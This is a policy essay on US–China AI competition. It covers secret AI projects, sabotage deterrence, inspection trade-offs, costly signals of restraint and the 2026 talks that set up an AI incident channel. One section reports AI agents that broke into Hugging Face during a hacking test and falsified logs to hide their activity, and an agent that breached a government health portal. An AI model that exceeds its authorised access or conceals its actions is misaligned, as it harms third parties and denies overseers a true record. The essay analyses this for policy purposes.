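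Kreps also admits that openness resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by hiding its progress, whether or not the other does. A country that discloses its progress while its rival hides may fall behind, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. Her argument and the race models therefore disagree less than they appear to. In the same race, openness could make war by mistake less likely and an accident more likely, so a government has to decide which it fears more.

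### Threatening a programme nobody can see

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, requires each side to see what the other is doing. To carry out the threat, a government must know that a dangerous project exists, where it is and how close it is to success. The rival must also believe that the government knows this. Mazarr doubted that intelligence about foreign AI would be good enough, and IAPS thought China might be unable to see inside a secret American programme.

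Whether a threat of sabotage deters a secret project depends partly on the chance of discovery, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a state would gain 50 if the project succeeded and lose 100 if a rival discovered and wrecked it. If the probability of discovery is q, the project's expected value is 50 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which is positive whenever q is below one-third. A rival with a one in five chance of discovering the project would therefore not deter the state.

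False alarms weaken deterrence even more. Suppose that q is 0.5, so that racing has an expected value of −25 and the threat of attack seems to deter it. If a nervous rival would attack on mere suspicion 30 percent of the time, a state that holds back still expects to lose 30, so it does better to race. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs intelligence good enough to detect states that are racing and to avoid attacks on states that aren't.

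Supporters of the proposal can answer that the racing state does not know q either, and may hold back because it cannot rule out that a rival has spies in its laboratories. This uncertainty could deter a cautious leader, though a reckless one might take it as a reason to go ahead.

A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its AI facilities. Karl Mueller includes concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. A threat of sabotage meant to restrain a project could therefore lead a state to hide it, which would make it harder for the rival to monitor the project or confirm that it has stopped. The rival may also see the concealment as preparation for something worse.

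### Finding a secret project

Kreps suggests that governments could follow AI development by tracking and auditing computing hardware and looking for patterns of energy use. How much this would reveal depends on the size of the project. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a training run of that size would need about 21,000 chips and 30 megawatts over 90 days, or about 5,000 chips and 7 megawatts over a full year.

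A run ten times larger would need 300 megawatts for 90 days, and a purpose-built site of that size would be difficult to disguise. But a government willing to take longer, or to split the work among several sites, could make its facilities look like ordinary commercial data centres. These figures cover only one training run, and a real programme would need more for experiments and failures.

The chance that a hidden project will be found depends on how long it takes as well as its size. Suppose that a foreign intelligence agency has a 5 percent chance each month of noticing something revealing. The agency would have a 71 percent chance of finding a secret data centre that a government might need two years to build (1 − 0.95²⁴), but a 14 percent chance of finding a three-month training run at an existing commercial site.

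This affects what an agency can conclude when it finds nothing. If it started with a 30 percent belief that the rival had a secret project, two years of fruitless searching for a new data centre should reduce that belief to about 11 percent. Three months of searching for a run inside a known data centre should reduce it only to 27 percent. These calculations treat each month as a fresh chance of detection, which overstates how much the agency learns from finding nothing, because a site that is well hidden this month will probably be well hidden next month too.

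Secrecy can itself be evidence of a hidden programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, where leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

### Why inspectors cannot simply look

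Besides spying, two governments can learn about each other's weapons by agreeing to mutual inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom do. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring also reveals other things, such as where the inspected state is weak, and the inspecting state may exploit what it learns. If any inspection thorough enough to verify the agreement would give away too much, no agreement is possible.

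Their model describes a state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. The first state keeps to a deal if what it would lose by exposure is at least as great as what it could gain by cheating. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying.

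Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 30, k is 0.5 and S is 5. The expected gain from cheating is then 2.5. If spies alone give a τ of 0.2, the chance of exposure is 0.28 and the expected loss is 1.4, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise τ to 0.6, the expected loss is 3.2 and the state complies. The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.44. But if the inspectors also learn enough to sabotage the other side's data centres or copy its best model, their government may gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. The state under inspection will foresee this and refuse them entry.

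Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which each navy could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections partly because it thought the Americans would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

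AI makes both halves of the trade-off worse. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look very closely at a data centre, and AI is so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that they would see a great deal else. An inspector with full access to a large data centre might learn about a country's banks, its hospitals and its best AI model. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it has a limited number of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, and an inspector at an enrichment plant learns mostly about enrichment.

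Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that the monitor never mistakes compliance for cheating. This is optimistic for AI, since a permitted training run could resemble a forbidden one.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, instead of limiting the technology. Leading states and companies would form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems and could shut other companies out of their markets. But a state would not mark a system it wanted to hide, so the cartel would help more with AI that armed forces are willing to acknowledge than with the secret projects that rivals fear most.

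These obstacles can change, though. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to sign arms agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge by accepting light monitoring, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks. By this account, a change of leader might make possible an AI inspection deal that had looked impossible.

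### Which response does secrecy favour?

Secrecy alone should change a government's view of its rival's intentions only a little, because a peaceful state may also hide its AI to prevent theft, sabotage or tighter export controls. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is an aggressor. If an aggressor would hide its programme 90 percent of the time and a peaceful state 60 percent of the time, learning that the rival is hiding its programme should raise the government's estimate to about 27 percent. Governments that treat concealment as proof of hostility are overreacting, and the error matters most when they expect AI to be decisive.

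| What the government believes | Response that secrecy favours |
|---|---|
| AI will not be decisive | Watching and talking, since a surprise would do limited harm |
| AI may be decisive, and the project could be anywhere | Arming, protecting its own systems and economic coercion |
| AI may be decisive, and it has just found the project unfinished | Attack or an ultimatum, if it thinks that force would work |
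| The rival hides because it is afraid | Reassurance, and limits that each side can check by itself |

When a rival's AI project is hidden, governments usually respond by arming, because they can do so without knowing where the project is. Export controls don't require a known location either, since they restrict the chips that any project would need. An attack would have to cover many sites to be sure of hitting the right one, which would make it more like the start of a general war than a limited strike.

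The third case is the most dangerous because a discovery ends the uncertainty all at once and may leave little time to act before the rival finishes the project or moves it. Kennedy had this problem in Cuba, but he could surround the island with ships while he negotiated. A training run can't be blockaded by sea, and a government that discovered one might have only weeks before the model was finished and the rival could copy it to other sites.

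Two governments that cannot see each other's AI programmes can still negotiate, but about different things. Secrecy prevents the monitoring that a limit on computing power needs. They can set up a hotline for AI accidents or exchange advice on keeping models out of the hands of terrorists, because neither step requires monitoring or forces a government to reveal how good its best model is.

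## Can a government change how its rival sees its AI?

A government can make its AI look somewhat less threatening to a rival, but it will struggle to prove that it would stay peaceful after gaining a decisive advantage. Promises are too easy to make to prove this, and the measures that might prove it are untried or beyond current technology. Smaller steps, such as agreeing to report accidents, are easier because the rival has to take less on trust. The United States and China agreed on a few such steps in 2026 while both kept building up their military AI.

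### Signals that cost something

Patell and Guest consider a rival that fears the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to threaten the rival's survival, which they call trampling. They define restraint as persuading the rival that the United States would not do this even if it could. A private assurance is weak evidence, because an aggressor would offer the same one. A costly signal is better evidence if the cost would deter an aggressor from sending it. Patell and Guest use four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the government bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

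| Kind of signal | When the government pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | The president vows in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government gives foreign researchers computing time worth billions of dollars |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to paying every year for an international AI safety centre |
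| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | The government places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it tramples another country |

The vow and the escrow come from Patell and Guest, and the other two examples are illustrations.

Sunk and installment costs reveal little in this situation. Suppose a preventive attack would cost the United States 40, and a large enough payment would be sure to avert it. A restrained government would pay up to 40. An aggressive one that expected to gain 100 by dominating other countries would pay up to 140, because averting the attack would also let it collect the 100. It could therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, so the rival would learn nothing.

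Tying hands, or making a promise that a government would be punished for breaking, works better in principle because the government faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer need to deal with them.

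Reducible costs are sums a government gets back if it keeps its promise, so they don't rely on reputation. If a government put 120 in escrow and could gain 100 by breaking its promise, it would lose 20 overall by breaking it and get the full 120 back by keeping it. Patell and Guest think this is among the more promising kinds of signal, but no government has used escrow in this way, and the sums would have to be enormous.

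All four kinds face two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is a form of the commitment problem. The signal has to work after AI has transformed the balance of power, when costs that look large today may be trivial. If AI raised the gain from trampling from 100 to 1,000, an escrow of 120 would no longer deter an aggressor. The second is that good behaviour now is weak evidence of how a country would behave once nobody could resist it.

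The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change with a new leader or a new opportunity, as Jervis pointed out. Standard models of signalling leave this out because they assume that a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence of the state's current aims.

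### Making an attack impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible rather than only discourage it. The US government could ensure that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that had these abilities but refused to use them against other countries, even if their own operators asked. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear American AI.

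Patell and Guest list several reasons why no government could offer one soon:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply train the refusals away.
- The rival would have to verify both that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed, which would require inspections that few governments would allow.
- A harmless model could still help to invent a material or a process that people then used in weapons.
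- A harmless model could help to build a dangerous successor. Rules that passed from each model to the next might prevent this, but they could also stop developers from correcting a model's faulty goals.

Developers could already add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their published model specifications, which set out how their AI systems should behave. They could later rewrite these documents, so the commitment would be a signal and not a guarantee. Chips that enforced limits on what a model could do would be harder to get around, but they may take several years to develop.

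These problems are most severe when the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible under uncertainty, because the rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of abuse was below 20 percent. If the rival instead saw a 70 percent chance that the advantage was possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, it would put the chance of an American advantage at 56 percent. It would then hold back as long as it thought the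 chance of abuse was below about 36 percent.

The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would have to last only until then. But a striking demonstration could remove much of the rival's doubt within days, so a government that wants to benefit from uncertainty has to start reassuring its rival early. American policy in 2026 mostly worked against such reassurance, since Trump's June memorandum sought a lasting AI advantage over every adversary.

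### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures have a narrower aim than restraint. They make it less likely that one side will misread what the other is doing, without limiting either side's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon.

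American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set rules for signalling, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. In 1975 the United States, Canada and almost all European states agreed at Helsinki to give three weeks' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, so that neighbours would not mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm added inspections.

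These measures did not stop the arms race. The two superpowers together had about twice as many nuclear warheads in 1986 as in 1963. The measures addressed the danger that a government would misread events, and a government can want to avoid an accidental war while still trying to get ahead.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS, proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It also suggests marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, sharing information about how armed forces test AI, and keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. Rules agreed in advance matter more for drones than for crewed ships, because there may be no way to get an explanation from a drone by radio. These proposals suit machines that other countries' forces can see, and would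 do less about a model running in a data centre.

Unofficial talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, have mostly produced shared language. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security, where participants have worked on common definitions of AI terms. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither the definitions nor the red lines bind any government. Scholars had also discussed human control of nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, but it is hard to show that the presidents took the idea from them.

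### The official talks

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to it. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The understanding on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, which began in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had also negotiated over tariffs, led the dialogue. Their role gave the talks senior backing but also made it easier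 for a trade dispute to interrupt them.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did announce a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits.

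The United States and China did not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical, although Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November. The difference in names probably matters little for preventing accidents. It could matter more if the governments tried to limit the most powerful systems, because "super intelligence" usually means something beyond today's AI.

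The White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods could correct some errors in each government's picture of the other. A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's did, so governments using the same method would be less likely to draw opposite conclusions about the same model. However, Bessent did not mention sharing results.

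Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" but also as covering "major military actions", which is much narrower. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's account said that both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

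The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised exchange. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

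The incident did not cause a diplomatic crisis because Hugging Face was not a foreign government. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network or power company, Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated and deliberately concealed attack from an American company's systems. Chinese military researchers have tended to see American companies as extensions of the state. Washington could not have offered a reliable explanation for about nine days because OpenAI did not have one. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so such incidents can cross borders.

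A channel could help by letting a government explain an incident before its rival reacts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival puts the chance of a state attack at 70 percent and of an accident at 30 percent. It thinks a government whose AI had escaped control would report the accident 90 percent of the time, and that a government behind an attack would falsely claim an accident 30 percent of the time. A report of an accident should then lower its estimate of an attack to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.27), or about 44 percent. Technical records, or an offer of help in shutting the agents down, would lower it further, because an attacker would be less willing to provide them.

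On the same assumptions, silence should raise the estimate to 0.49 / 0.52, or about 94 percent. That estimate would be dangerously wrong if the other government was silent because its companies had not yet noticed the accident. If the victim knew that the other government would learn of an accident in time to report it in only 30 percent of cases, silence would leave the estimate at 70 percent. A channel without good domestic reporting could therefore make a crisis worse, since the victim may expect a call that the other government does not know it should make.

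Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, with the channel used mainly for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more calls and reveal more weaknesses, while a high one might leave the two governments with no practice in using the channel when the first real call came.

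### What talks can give away

Governments can use talks to learn about a rival's AI as well as to reassure the rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials recommend the talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and they have the same incentive to learn about American AI. Triolo thinks the incident channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A report that an agent escaped through a particular flaw would help the other side fix its own systems, but it could also show where to attack.

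A government might also use talks to gain time. One that is behind could discuss limits while it catches up. One that is ahead could propose a pause that preserves its lead, which is why Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for a slowdown. But talks gain time only if they lead the rival to hold back. The dialogue and the incident channel required neither country to slow its research, so neither gained much at the other's expense. The danger would grow if the talks turned to limits on training.

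A more serious objection, from the deterrence model, is that an aggressor may take reassurance for weakness. The risk depends on what the reassuring government gives up. A hotline takes away no military power, so even an aggressor would learn little about the government's resolve. A foreclosure guarantee could remove abilities that the United States would want in a war with an aggressor. To leave the country able to resist an attack, the guarantee would have to rule out conquest but not defence, which is hard to do with general-purpose AI.

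Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to make war less likely, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win one. Their argument is persuasive if fear would drive the rival to attack, but a rival that is also greedy would need to be deterred as well as reassured. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a government may not find out whether its rival believed its signals until it is too late.

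### Alarm and talks in the same months

The talks grew while each government was becoming more worried about AI.

| 2026 | Talks | Military and economic measures |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | Agreement in Beijing to start new AI safety talks | Trump orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster |
| September | First dialogue, plan for an incident channel | Advisory accusing Chinese developers of distillation; Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command |
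| November | Understanding on human control of military AI | New American limits on chips and on renting computing power abroad |

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports the plans for the new command, as well as Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" with China and his warning that "whoever wins SI wins".

The talks advanced even as alarm about AI grew, probably because the governments feared two different things. They feared each other's AI, which is a reason to arm and impose export controls, and they feared accidents that neither side wanted, which both can reduce by talking. Bessent expressed both fears in one interview on 20 November. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said America had to stay ahead, then said that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

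The sequence of events does not show that alarm caused the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to them in May, before the Hugging Face attack, and needed something to announce because they were due to meet three times that year. The incidents may still have influenced the agenda, since Bessent named agents acting out of control among the risks under discussion before the September summit.

The talks also demanded much less of the two governments than the arming did. Neither is publicly known to have given up a weapon, a model or a chip restriction for them, and Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA.
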